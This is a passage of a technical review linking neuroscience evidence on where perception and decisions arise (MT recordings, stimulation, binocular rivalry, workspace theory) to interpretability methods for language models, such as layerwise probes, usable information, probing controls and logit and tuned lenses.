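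Across 299 cells in four monkeys, the pooled value was 0.553 when the dots moved entirely at random, 0.557 for motion in the preferred direction and 0.534 for motion in the opposite direction. On average, a cell fired only about 7 percent more when the monkey chose the cell's preferred direction. The relationship between firing and choice was just as strong when the monkeys saw exactly the same dots every time, so it did not come from accidental differences between the displays. It disappeared when the dots were outside the part of the visual field the cell responds to.

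This correlation could arise because MT influences the decision or because the decision influences MT. Britten and colleagues favoured the first explanation because the difference in firing appeared within about 50 milliseconds of the start of the response and then stayed constant. Later work made this less certain. Nienborg and Cumming (2009) recorded from V2 during a different task and found that the stimulus's influence on the choice and the choice-related activity changed in opposite directions over the course of a trial. If the cells' fluctuations simply drove the choice, both should have changed in the same direction. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons* (Zaidel, DeAngelis and Angelaki, 2017) compared two areas whose cells had similar tuning while monkeys judged their own motion. The tuning mostly reflected sensory input in one area and the choice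 in the other. *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding* (Levi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that even MT responses had parts that could not be explained as consequences of reading out the motion.

Neighbouring cells tend to fluctuate together, so a cell's activity can predict the decision even if the cell has no influence on it, because it fluctuates along with cells that do. Choice probability also doesn't identify a single stage. *Processing of motion boundary orientation in macaque V2* (2021) reports an average of 0.59 for cells in V2, an earlier stage than MT, that are sensitive to the edges between moving regions. The monkeys were doing a different task, so the higher number doesn't mean that V2 matters more.

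Stimulation provides more direct evidence. MT cells with the same preferred direction lie together in columns, and Newsome and colleagues passed a weak current into such columns on half the trials. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of 62 sites, and at 29 of these it shifted the monkey's choices towards the column's preferred direction. In two example experiments, the shift matched the effect of an extra 7.7 and 20.1 percent of the dots moving in that direction. In one case, moving the electrode by a quarter of a millimetre reversed the effect. The monkey answered by looking at one of two lights, whose positions varied between experiments, so the current probably changed the evidence about motion rather than the eye movement.

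A monkey's eye movement still doesn't show what the monkey saw, but human patients can describe the effect of a current. Parvizi and colleagues (2012) stimulated face-selective areas in a man who had electrodes in his brain for medical reasons, and he said that the face of the person in front of him had changed into someone else's. This is evidence about how things looked to him, though it relies on his report.

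Newsome and colleagues also destroyed small parts of MT with a toxin. The next day, the monkeys needed three to eight times as many dots to move together in the affected half of the visual field. They did as well as before in the other half, and judged the orientation of stationary stripes normally in both cases where the researchers tested this. With daily practice, one monkey recovered within a week. Destroying all of MT on one side caused a smaller but permanent impairment, which suggests that other pathways can take over part of its function.

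A state can change a response that does not normally require it. The lateral intraparietal area (LIP) lies between MT and the centres that control eye movements, and its activity closely follows the developing decision. Stimulating LIP can influence the monkeys' decisions. But when Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) temporarily silenced it, the monkeys judged the dots about as well as before, whereas silencing MT severely impaired their judgments.

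### Decodable information and information that the animal uses

Williams, Dang and Kanwisher (2007), in *Only some spatial patterns of fMRI response are read out in task performance*, looked for a similar distinction in people. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. While people sorted shapes into categories, the pattern across voxels distinguished the categories both in early visual areas and in the lateral occipital complex, a later region involved in recognising objects. The patterns in the later region carried more information about the category when the person answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. The patterns in the early areas did not, so there was no sign that they affected the answer.

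Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, use the term "intersection information" for the relevant quantity, which is the information about the stimulus that also informs the choice. Suppose the dots move upwards on 100 trials, and two groups of cells, A and B, each signal the direction correctly on 80 of them. The groups err independently, and the monkey always gives the answer that A signals.

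| Signals | Trials | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A right, B right | 64 | 64 |
| A right, B wrong | 16 | 16 |
| A wrong, B right | 16 | 0 |
| A wrong, B wrong | 4 | 0 |

A decoder does equally well with either group. If downward trials follow the same pattern and are equally common, each group carries about 0.28 bits of information about the direction. But the monkey answers correctly on all 80 trials where A is right and on none of the 20 where A is wrong. It answers correctly on 80 percent of trials both when B is right (64 of 80) and when B is wrong (16 of 20), so B's errors make no difference. B still agrees with the monkey's answer on 68 trials because both usually follow the dots, so someone who only counted agreements would wrongly conclude that the monkey uses B.

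A third group of cells might reflect the monkey's habit of repeating its last answer. Their firing would help predict the choice but carry no information about the dots, so it would have no intersection information either. However, cells that merely registered the monkey's answer after the decision would produce the same table as A. For this reason, Panzeri and colleagues want researchers to combine such statistics with interventions that change the cells' activity.

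In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein object to what they call the decoder's dictum, the assumption that successfully decoding information from a pattern of brain activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A classifier can use any regularity in the data, whether or not the rest of the brain can use it. This is especially clear for fMRI, since a voxel combines the activity of a great many cells and no cell receives that combined signal as input. The dictum's defenders point out that a linear classifier only computes a weighted sum, as a neuron roughly does. Ritchie and colleagues answer that this means the brain could use the information but doesn't show that it does. They recommend linking the decoded pattern to behaviour, for example by checking whether people respond faster to stimuli whose patterns lie further from the classifier's boundary. Finding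 such a link would strengthen the case that the brain uses the information, although the example of B suggests that the link could still be indirect.

### Binocular rivalry

In the motion task, the stimulus and the percept usually agree, but binocular rivalry separates them. If one eye sees stripes tilted to the left and the other sees stripes tilted right, people see one set for a few seconds, then the other, although nothing on the screen changes. In *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, Leopold and Logothetis trained two monkeys to report with levers which stripes they saw. To check that the monkeys weren't pressing at random, the experimenters sometimes replaced the conflicting images with matching ones, and the monkeys reported these correctly more than 95 percent of the time.

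| Area | Cells whose firing changed with the reported percept |
|---|---|
| V1 and V2 | 6 of 33 (18%) |
| V4 | 26 of 68 (38%) |
| MT, in an earlier study | 43% |
| Inferotemporal cortex and nearby areas | Almost all |

The last row comes from *The role of temporal cortical areas in perceptual organization* (Sheinberg and Logothetis, 1997), which used pictures of objects instead of stripes. The rise across the table suggests that the visual system settles on one interpretation gradually, not at a single stage. But "changed with the percept" covers several kinds of cell. Of the 26 such cells in V4, only twelve fired most when the monkey saw their preferred stripes. Six fired most when the monkey did not see them, and eight had no preferred orientation under normal viewing.

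Recordings from a later visual area in humans gave similar results. *Single-neuron correlates of visual consciousness in human lateral occipital complex* (2025) describes 78 visually responsive units in patients who saw a face with one eye and a place with the other. In three electrode arrays, a decoder could identify the coming percept about 1.5 seconds before the patient pressed a button to report it.

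Other results weaken the idea that later areas contain only what the subject sees. In *A new no-report paradigm* (2020), the image shown to each eye had its own small spot, and the experimenters inferred which image the subject saw from which spot the subject's eyes followed. In six people who also reported what they saw by pressing buttons, the inference matched the reports 93 percent of the time on average. The experimenters then recorded from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys that had never learned to report a percept, and found that face cells encoded the suppressed image as well as the visible one. A percept can therefore change the firing of nearly every cell in an area without removing information about the suppressed image.

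The table's entries for the earliest stages are also uncertain. Single-cell recordings have not found cells in the lateral geniculate nucleus that follow the percept, according to *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* (2023). Yet Yildirim and Schneider (2023), in *Neural Dynamics during Binocular Rivalry*, found that the fMRI signal there did follow it in three people. This may be because fMRI also responds to signals arriving from later areas, even if they hardly change how often the local cells fire. If so, the earliest stage found to follow the percept depends on the method used.

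### Crick and Koch on primary visual cortex

In *Are we aware of neural activity in primary visual cortex?* (1995), Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued that we are not aware of activity in this area, known as V1. They assumed that the function of visual awareness is to give the parts of the brain that plan and carry out voluntary actions, including speech, a usable interpretation of the scene. These parts lie at the front of the brain, and in macaque monkeys V1 has no direct connections to them. Crick and Koch concluded that we must instead be aware of activity in later areas that do have such connections. They accepted that normal vision needs V1, but it also needs the retina, and hardly anyone thinks we are aware of activity there.

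The rivalry results fit this view, since most V1 cells keep firing for a stimulus that the monkey does not see. Aftereffects fit it too. After someone looks at tilted lines for a while, vertical lines appear to tilt the other way. Logothetis reviews rivalry experiments in which this effect depended on how long the tilted lines were in front of the eye, not on how long the person saw them. The brain evidently processed the lines' orientation, at least as far as V1, even while the person did not see them.

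The philosopher Ned Block (1996) objected to the premise. The missing connections may mean that activity in V1 is not directly available for reasoning and action, but whether that activity is part of an experience is a separate question, unless experience is the same thing as such availability. Signals from V1 do reach the front of the brain through other areas, so one could also ask why an indirect connection isn't enough. Crick and Koch have a good answer, which is that the retina would then qualify too.

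Another reply is that V1 also receives feedback from later areas, so the same cells may contribute to awareness later on even if their first response does not. Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) used magnetic pulses over MT to make people see moving flashes. A second pulse over V1 shortly afterwards disrupted the percept. This suggests that the percept depends on signals returning to V1, although activity there can be necessary for a percept without being what the person perceives. In a brain with feedback, "stage" has to mean both a place and a time.

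### Ignition

*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes global neuronal workspace theory, in which the brain is a collection of specialised processors, most of which work without awareness. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of information when a network of cells with long-range connections selects it and makes it available to the other processors. The person can then report it, remember it and reason with it. The cells belong to many regions but are most common in the prefrontal, parietal and higher temporal cortex.

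The theory predicts that information enters this workspace abruptly, which is called ignition. A stimulus too weak to notice produces a brief, limited wave of activity. If the stimulus is slightly stronger, the activity suddenly grows after about 250 milliseconds, spreads across the cortex and sustains itself. A stimulus exactly at the threshold should produce a large late response on some trials and almost none on others. If entry were gradual, most responses would be intermediate. Sergent and colleagues (2021) found the predicted split in brain activity for faint sounds, whether or not listeners had to report them.

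Much of the evidence for the theory, however, comes from people who report what they perceive, and reporting takes planning and attention. Frässle and colleagues (2014) used people's eyes to infer what they saw during binocular rivalry, and found that much of the frontal activity disappeared when people did not have to report it. The Cogitate Consortium (2025) tested the theory against a competitor, with predictions agreed in advance. It found information about what people saw in the prefrontal cortex, but not about every feature tested, and it generally did not find the ignition that the theory predicted when an image disappeared. The late, widespread activity may therefore partly reflect reporting rather than perception.

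### Illusions that affect report but not grasping

Aglioti, DeSouza and Goodale (1995) compared people's judgements of size with their grasping. A disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. People misjudged the disc's size, but when they reached for it, they opened their fingers by an amount that mostly matched its true size. Goodale and David Milner had proposed that the route towards the temporal lobe serves conscious perception while the route towards the parietal lobe guides action. If so, the answer to "what size does the person see?" depends on whether the response measured is a judgement or a grasp.

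Franz and colleagues (2000) objected that the tasks did not match, because people compared two discs with opposite surroundings in the judgement task, so both illusions contributed, but dealt with only one disc when grasping. When people judged one disc at a time, the illusion affected judgement and grasping to a similar degree. Defenders of the original result suggested that the fingers might be avoiding the surrounding circles as if they were obstacles. Kopiske and colleagues (2016) tested this with 144 people in four laboratories and found an effect on grasping that obstacle avoidance could not explain, so this illusion is now weak evidence for two separate routes.

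The theory has better support from a patient known as D.F., who suffered brain damage from carbon monoxide. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) found that she could not report the orientation of a slot but turned a card to the correct angle when she put it through the slot. Researchers still disagree about how completely the two routes separate in a healthy brain.

### What carries over to artificial networks

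The difference between decodable and used information also applies to artificial networks. The table for A and B would look the same if they were two directions in a language model's activations. Steering and ablation are the network equivalents of stimulation and removal, and they are more precise because they can target a single direction. The LIP case is a reason to try both.

Choice probability is hard to apply to transformers, because a transformer's activations normally don't vary when its input tokens stay the same. If the model picks the next word at random, it does so after the last layer, so the activations before two different words can be identical. A researcher can vary the input or add noise, but that introduces variation the model doesn't normally have.

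The direction of influence is clearer in a transformer than in visual area MT. While the model computes one word, layer 20 can't affect layer 10, so a correlation between layer 10 and that word can't be due to feedback from a decision made in later layers. Once the model has written the word, though, the word becomes part of the input, and the early layers at later positions can reflect a decision the model has already made.

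Crick and Koch's argument relies on anatomy that transformers lack. Even a transformer's first layer has a direct route to the output through the residual stream, unless later layers cancel what it added. Rivalry depends on time, and a network that makes a single pass over a fixed image can't alternate between two interpretations, so researchers can only compare layers or separate runs.

Ignition in the brain has only a partial parallel in transformers. An abrupt switch in activity needs only a nonlinear step, and a study of Claude reports such a switch across its layers. But in the brain, the activity also sustains itself through loops between regions, and Dehaene and Naccache count the near absence of self-sustaining activity in transformers as a key difference. They add that successive layers might play the role of successive moments, and that a model's own output gives it a kind of loop.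 Neither would make the activity at a given layer and position last, because the network computes it only once.

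## Decoding: what probes recover at each depth

Anyone with access to a network's weights can read every activation, whereas a neuroscientist can record from only a small share of a brain's cells. Researchers can therefore train a separate probe for a given property on each layer and plot the probes' accuracy against the layer, which gives a depth curve. Whether the highest point of the curve shows where the model represents the property depends on what a probe measures.

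### The probing procedure

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 language models for a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for both "walk" and "walked"), and its inflection, such as the past tense. For every layer, they fitted a separate probe to the residual stream at the chosen word, or at its last token if the word had several. They used 70 percent of the labelled sentences to train the probes, 10 percent to choose their settings and 20 percent to test them.

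For a linear probe, the fitting step has an exact solution. Let X be a table with one row for each training word and one column for each number in the activation. Y has one column for each possible label, with a 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The probe's weights are

```
W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY
```

where I is the identity matrix. For a new activation h, the probe chooses the label with the highest score in hW. The constant λ, which Li and Subramani set to 0.01, keeps the weights small so that the probe relies less on accidents of the training sample.

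Some properties, such as the topic of a text, don't belong to any one word. To probe for them, researchers either average the activations over all positions (mean pooling) or read a single position, which may be the last token or a special summary token that some models place at the start of the text.

### Why the input always has the most information

Let Y be some property of the input, such as which country it mentions, and let h_k be the complete state after layer k, at all positions. Harding's measure of information, usually called mutual information, is then I(Y; h_k). We can split the information in two neighbouring layers in two ways:

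```
I(Y; h_k, h_k+1) = I(Y; h_k)   + I(Y; h_k+1 | h_k)
I(Y; h_k, h_k+1) = I(Y; h_k+1) + I(Y; h_k | h_k+1)
```

The last term in the first line is zero, because someone who knows h_k can calculate h_k+1 and learns nothing new from it. The last term in the second line can't be negative. It follows that

```
I(Y; h_k+1) ≤ I(Y; h_k)
```

This is the data-processing inequality, which *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons* (2025) applies to every layer of a simple network. Repeating the step layer by layer, back to the text, proves the earlier point that the input always has the most information.

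The inequality also allows every layer to carry the same amount of information. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) claims in its title that different inputs always lead to different outputs. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) claims only that a transformer can be invertible once we restrict the possible inputs. It isn't invertible for arbitrary vectors, because attention and normalisation can turn different vectors into the same one. If no two texts produce the same state, every layer contains all the information in the text, and mutual information can't rank the layers.

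Image networks appear to lose more. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* measured how much of each layer's own input a linear decoder could reconstruct from that layer's output. In seven of nine networks, the share of variance the decoder recovered fell from about 100 percent in the first layer to between 10 and 40 percent in the last, excluding layers that process each pixel position separately. These figures are lower bounds on what remains, because larger decoders recovered more wherever a layer compressed its input.

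The inequality applies to the whole state. The vector at a single position can gain information, because the next layer computes it from several vectors:

```
h_k+1,i = f(h_k,1 , … , h_k,i)
```

Here i is the position in the text. The vectors at all positions up to i together set the limit, not the vector at i alone. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), for example, a probe predicted how many more tokens Qwen3-4B would write as it solved a school maths problem. The error was high at the embedding, where the vector reflects only the current token. It fell mostly in the middle third of the network, then levelled off at an average of around 80 tokens. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) also found, from an estimate of entropy, that the vectors at a given position carry more information in deeper layers.

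### Usable information

A probe can't extract everything that an activation contains, so its accuracy isn't a measure of mutual information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a quantity that comes closer. They first fix a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The loss of a predictor is −log₂ of the probability that it gives to the correct answer. Then

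```
H_V(Y)      = lowest average loss in V without the activation
H_V(Y | h)  = lowest average loss in V with the activation
I_V(h → Y)  = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | h)
```

The last line is the usable information. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible predictor, and it is proportional to the share of variance explained (R²) if V contains only certain linear predictors. Many probing studies report R².

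Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow from one layer to the next. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages, which in Shannon's sense contain everything about the sender's plans, though a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Decrypting the messages makes that information usable without adding to it.

A single layer of a neural network can increase the information that a linear probe can use. Suppose two inputs a and b are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and we want to know whether they match. The inputs determine the answer, so they contain 1 bit of information about it. But no weighted sum of a and b separates the matching pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) from the other two. A linear probe on the inputs achieves its lowest average loss by giving both answers a probability of 50 percent, as it would without the inputs, so the usable information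 is 0. If the next layer computes |a − b|, a linear probe on the result can be right every time, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio trained a linear classifier on each layer of deep image networks and found that the classes became easier to separate with depth. The later layers contained no more information about the class than the pixels did, but a linear classifier could use more of it.

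A probe that outperforms the model's output is weak evidence of hidden knowledge. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) examined a model that generates human movement by gradually removing noise. At each step, the model produces an estimate of the finished movement. A linear probe on the last layer predicted the finished movement's balance more accurately than a calculation from the estimate did. The model computes the estimate from that same layer, so the estimate can't contain anything about the outcome that the layer and the noisy input lack. But the probe may do better only because it can use more of the information available to it than the calculation can, so the result doesn't establish that the layer holds information about balance that is missing from the estimate. Training a linear probe on the estimate as well would make the comparison fairer.

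The choice of V should therefore depend on the question. If we want to know what the rest of the network could use, V should resemble the operations in later layers. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that this favours linear probes, because attention and the final output matrix read the residual stream linearly. They tested the idea by training a small transformer on division modulo 97 with a nonlinear output instead of the usual linear one. The network reached about 95 percent accuracy, but a linear probe on the same states reached only about 20 percent. In some runs, where the network happened to arrange the numbers in a circle, the linear probe succeeded too.

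But the linear argument doesn't cover a whole transformer, because each layer's feed-forward part is nonlinear and can compute something like the match between a and b. Layer 11 may still be able to use a property that a linear probe misses at layer 10.

### Controls for the probe and the input

Researchers train probes on the correct answers, so a probe can learn to solve the task itself. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) lists this among the main unsolved problems of the method. A common control comes from Hewitt and Liang (2019), who gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog", for example, might always have label 7. These labels follow no rule of language, so a probe can only memorise them. If a probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 95 percent on the arbitrary labels, its selectivity, the difference between the two scores,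 is just 2 points, and the high score is weak evidence that the network represents parts of speech. Jin and Rinard note that on some tasks, probes for random labels have often been about as accurate as probes for the real labels.

Two other controls measure how much of a probe's score can be achieved without a trained model. One applies the same probe to a network of the same design with random weights, and the other trains a classifier directly on the input. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, used both on eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, which read technical drawings as lists of shapes and coordinates. One probe classified the relation between two shapes into one of eight classes, including parallel, tangent and "no relation". Another classified whether the whole drawing had too few constraints to fix its shape, too many or the right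 number. The scores below are macro-F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and gives every class equal weight.

| Method | Relation between two shapes | Status of the whole drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| Linear classifier on the drawing's numbers | 0.372 | 0.384 |
| Decision trees on the drawing's numbers | 0.697 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe, untrained networks | 0.475–0.546 | 0.676–0.690 |
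| Linear probe, trained models | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Training added 0.17 to 0.22 to the scores for the relations, but only 0.04 to 0.05 to the score in the last column. Without the controls, the last column would look like the better evidence that the models had learned something. An untrained network still mixes its inputs in nonlinear ways, and a linear probe can apparently use some of these mixtures to judge the whole drawing.

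The relations can also be recovered from the input, since the decision trees did about as well as the probes on trained models. Training therefore changed how easily a linear probe could find the relations, which is what usable information measures. The benefit was clearest with only 400 labelled pairs, when probes on three of the models scored 0.611 to 0.627 and the decision trees scored at most 0.484.

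Liang and colleagues also tested the relation probe on shuffled labels, and it scored close to chance. This is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's, because when labels are shuffled pair by pair, nothing learned in training helps with the test, and even a very powerful probe should fail. A more revealing control changed the order in which the shapes appeared. This reduced the trained models' scores by 0.107 to 0.129, so a substantial part of the original score came from the order of the list. The reduced scores were still higher than those of the untrained networks.

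Jin and Rinard propose a stricter test. They trained a transformer on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text contained the first grid, the last grid and the instructions, but not the grids in between. They then trained a probe to recover those intermediate grids from the model's activations. The probe could succeed even if the activations only preserved the instructions, by computing the grids itself. They therefore trained a second probe to recover the grids that would result if the same instructions had different meanings. If the model only preserves the instructions, the second probe should do as well as the first, provided its task is no harder. Jin and Rinard conclude that their model represented the intermediate grids.

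Such a test requires an alternative world, which is easy to specify for a robot but not for grammar. As Jin and Rinard point out, nobody can say what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

Interpreting a score also requires an upper limit. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) uses both a floor, which is how well a chosen set of simple information can predict the property, and a ceiling, which is how well the full input could predict it. A score of 0.6 is impressive if the floor is 0.2 and the ceiling is 0.65, but not if the floor is 0.55 and the ceiling is 1.

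### Summarising a depth curve

Suppose a probe is right 60 percent of the time on the embedding (layer 0), and its accuracy then rises over three layers.

| Layer | Accuracy | Gain over the previous layer | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | | |
| 1 | 80% | 20 points | 57% |
| 2 | 85% | 5 points | 14% |
| 3 | 95% | 10 points | 29% |

The peak is at layer 3, but the largest gain is at layer 1. We could also average the layers, weighted by gain, which gives (1 × 20 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 10) / 35 = 1.71. The nearest layer to this average is layer 2, which has the smallest gain. The earliest layer that is nearly as good as the best is layer 2 if "nearly" means within 10 points, and layer 1 if it means within 15.

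These summaries have different uses. The peak shows where to attach the most accurate monitor, and the gains show which layers do the most to make the property decodable. The weighted average is useful for ordering many properties by depth, but it needn't correspond to any layer where something important happens.

Simple gains can also underestimate what a layer contributes, because a layer may discard old information while it adds new information. Suppose that probes on layers 4 and 5 are each 80 percent accurate, but a probe that receives both activations reaches 88 percent. Layer 5 has added something worth 8 points, although the depth curve is flat. Hewitt and colleagues (2021) developed conditional probing to measure such additions relative to the embedding. With B for the embedding and H for a later layer, the quantity is

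```
I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H)
```

As *How High Is 0.6?* recounts, deeper layers turned out to add more to the embedding than separate probes had suggested.

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, applied the same idea to neighbouring layers. They defined the gain at layer k as

```
gain_k = Acc([h_k ; h_k−1]) − Acc(h_k−1)
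```

where the brackets mean that the probe receives both activations, and they divided each positive gain by the sum of all positive gains.

Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that linguistic properties appear in BERT in the order in which older language software computed them: parts of speech, then sentence structure, names, the roles of participants in an event, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. They added that this order held only on average. On individual sentences, BERT could resolve an ambiguity later or use later results to revise earlier ones.

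Kunz and Kuhlmann tested two pairs of tasks in which one task should come later in the network than the other. In the first pair, the probe predicted the part of speech of words used in their most common way, such as "run" as a verb, or in a rarer way, such as "run" as a noun. The rarer use should depend more on context. In the second pair, the probe located a word's grammatical parent or its grandparent. In "the old dog barked", the parent of "old" is "dog" and the grandparent of "old" is "barked". The table gives averages over seven 12-layer BERT models for different languages.

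| Property | Layer with the highest accuracy | Layer with the largest conditional gain |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, common use | 3.6 | 2.1 |
| Part of speech, rarer use | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 |

Both pairs are in the expected order by peak accuracy, but by gain the first pair is reversed and the second is nearly tied. On average, the first three layers supplied about 76 percent of the total gain for both common and rarer uses of a word. The peak layer also varied widely between models. For common uses, it was layer 2 in the Turkish model and layer 6 in the German one, and for rarer uses it ranged from layer 4 to layer 11.

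Kunz and Kuhlmann tested only part of the sequence that Tenney and colleagues proposed, so their results don't refute it. But they show that the order in which properties peak can differ from the order in which the model processes them. A property can peak at layer 6 even if nearly all of its processing took place in layers 1 to 3, and the order in one model may not hold in another with the same design.

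### Curves from more recent models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, compared layers on 32 tasks that included classifying and grouping texts. Their models included the next-token transformers Pythia and Llama 3, as well as BERT and Mamba, which has no attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the model's training task.

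*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) agrees about the last layer but not the middle ones. Performance on most of its tasks improved from the early to the middle layers, declined, then recovered near the top. The best scores were typically in the last few layers, though not always the very last one. Both studies use the same family of benchmarks, so the type of task alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The models and how each study read out a text could also matter.

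*Reading Between the Layers*, which covers 25 fairly small models and 13 datasets, found that the best layer for decoding depends on the readout. The best layer was in the first third of the network in 61.1 percent of cases with mean pooling, and in the last third in 66.8 percent of cases with the summary token. This is probably because mean pooling can combine evidence from individual words right away, while attention must first move that evidence to the summary token. A researcher may therefore reach a different conclusion about whether a model represents a property early or late just by changing the readout.

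The difference between layers may also be small. Across 383 comparisons in that study, the best layer beat the last one by an average of 3 percentage points, and the last layer was the best in 23.5 percent of comparisons. Averages can hide large differences on some tasks, but a peak only slightly higher than its neighbours is a poor basis for a claim about location.

Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, compared properties that involve different numbers of objects. In a 28-layer Llama model, features of one object, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to decode at layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects, such as whether a church and an organ go together, were easiest to decode at layers 8 to 12, and analogies with four objects at layers 10 to 15. This fits the common view that later layers deal with more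 abstract properties.

In an 80-layer Llama model, by contrast, decoding of relations and analogies peaked at layers 12 to 16, declined, then peaked again at layers 25 to 33. Naming one best layer would hide this pattern. The two peaks were clearest in what the attention and feed-forward parts add to the residual stream. The second peak, at 31 to 41 percent of total depth, is close to where relations peaked in the smaller model (29 to 43 percent), so the earlier peak may be the new feature. Bogdan suggests that the level of abstraction goes up and down, or that several hierarchies run in parallel. The datasets were small, with sixty word pairs in one experiment and fifty analogies in another, but the double peak appeared in all four experiments of this kind.

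Other curves have no clear peak. In the study of technical drawings, scores for relations rose quickly in the early layers and then stayed high over a broad range. The highest scores came between 44 and 72 percent of depth, depending on the model, but the study sampled only eight depths in each model. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) found a plateau in a model that controls a robot from images and instructions. The probe, which estimated how far the robot had got with its task, failed completely on layers 0 to 4, began to work at layers 5 and 6, performed about equally well through most of the network and got worse at the last layer. The study concludes that the signal is "broadly available rather than localized to one site".

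### What a rise, a plateau or a fall can mean

A sharp rise, as in the robot model, is the most informative part of a curve. If a linear probe fails at layer 4 and succeeds at layer 6, the layers in between have moved the information to this position or put it into a form the probe can use. The controls have to show that an untrained network wouldn't produce the same rise.

A plateau in probe accuracy may only mean that the information stays in place, since whatever layer 6 adds to the residual stream remains there until a later layer cancels it. Equal accuracy across fifteen layers doesn't imply that all fifteen process the property. In an extreme case, Li and Subramani's probes for inflection mostly scored between 0.9 and 1.0 from the first layer to the last, and nonlinear probes did no better. The past tense is easy to decode at every layer, so these results give no reason to prefer one.

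A fall in probe accuracy is harder to interpret. In the same study, linear probes for the lemma were 80 to 100 percent accurate in the early layers and got steadily worse in later ones. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, accuracy fell from about 90 to 30 percent. Two-layer nonlinear probes were more accurate and declined less, so the later layers still contained some information about the lemma in a form that a linear probe couldn't use. Someone who used only linear probes would place the lemma in the first few layers, even though a more powerful probe could also find it much later.

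Information can also move to another position. Bogdan placed about 100 words of filler after the short texts and trained classifiers on the activation at the last filler word. The classifiers still decoded features of the objects in the opening sentence better than chance, but they worked best at deeper layers than before. A probe applied only at the word "apple" would miss this copy, and its results would suggest that the later layers no longer represent apples.

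None of these curves shows whether the network uses what the probe finds. On the same pairs of shapes, the eight models' answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344, compared with 0.683 to 0.725 for the probes. The probe scores alone don't predict how badly the models answer, or that Qwen3.5-9B answers far better than Mistral-7B, whose probe score is almost the same.

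## Reading a layer through the model's own output

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a property to look for and collect labelled examples of it. A lens requires neither, because it converts an intermediate activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, using the same matrix that turns the model's last layer into its output. It can therefore reveal a word that nobody thought to test for. The network itself also uses this matrix to read activations, but normally only those of the last layer, and lenses differ in how they compensate for the layers in between.

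### The logit lens

The simplest version, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 post by a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist. It applies the end of the network directly to the activation h_k after layer k:

```
logit lens:  softmax(U · norm(h_k))
```

U is the final matrix, and norm is the rescaling that normally comes before it. Each layer adds its result to the residual stream, so

```
h_last = h_k + everything the later layers add
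```

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix U to a layer's activations and leaves out what the later layers add. This works if the later layers do little to change the ranking of the tokens, which is a reasonable assumption near the output but often fails further back. The network may store "France" along one direction at layer 10 and along another at the last layer, and U is suited only to the latter. The logit lens then produces a list of unrelated word fragments, even if a probe could easily find the country.

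An unreadable result is therefore not evidence that the information is missing. Researchers have still learned something about the order of processing from readable results. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites lens studies in which multilingual models passed through an English-like state before producing another language, and in which false examples in a prompt disrupted a model's predictions only after a critical layer.

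### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues (2023) replaced the missing layers with a map that they fitted separately for each layer:

```
tuned lens:  softmax(U · norm(A_k · h_k + b_k))
```

Training adjusts the matrix A_k and the constant vector b_k until the readout matches the model's final output as closely as possible. The tuned lens therefore predicts the output better than the logit lens does. But like a trained probe, the fitted map can perform part of the computation itself, so a good prediction need not reflect what the model has computed so far. For example, if an activation shows only that the next word will be a colour, the map can already favour the most likely colour.

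In early layers, the tuned lens's success may not depend on the activation. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). In the first third of the network, A_k left the activation almost unchanged, and without b_k the tuned lens gave nearly the same readout as the logit lens. Since b_k is the same for every input, the tuned lens's advantage in these layers did not depend on the particular text.

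### The Jacobian lens

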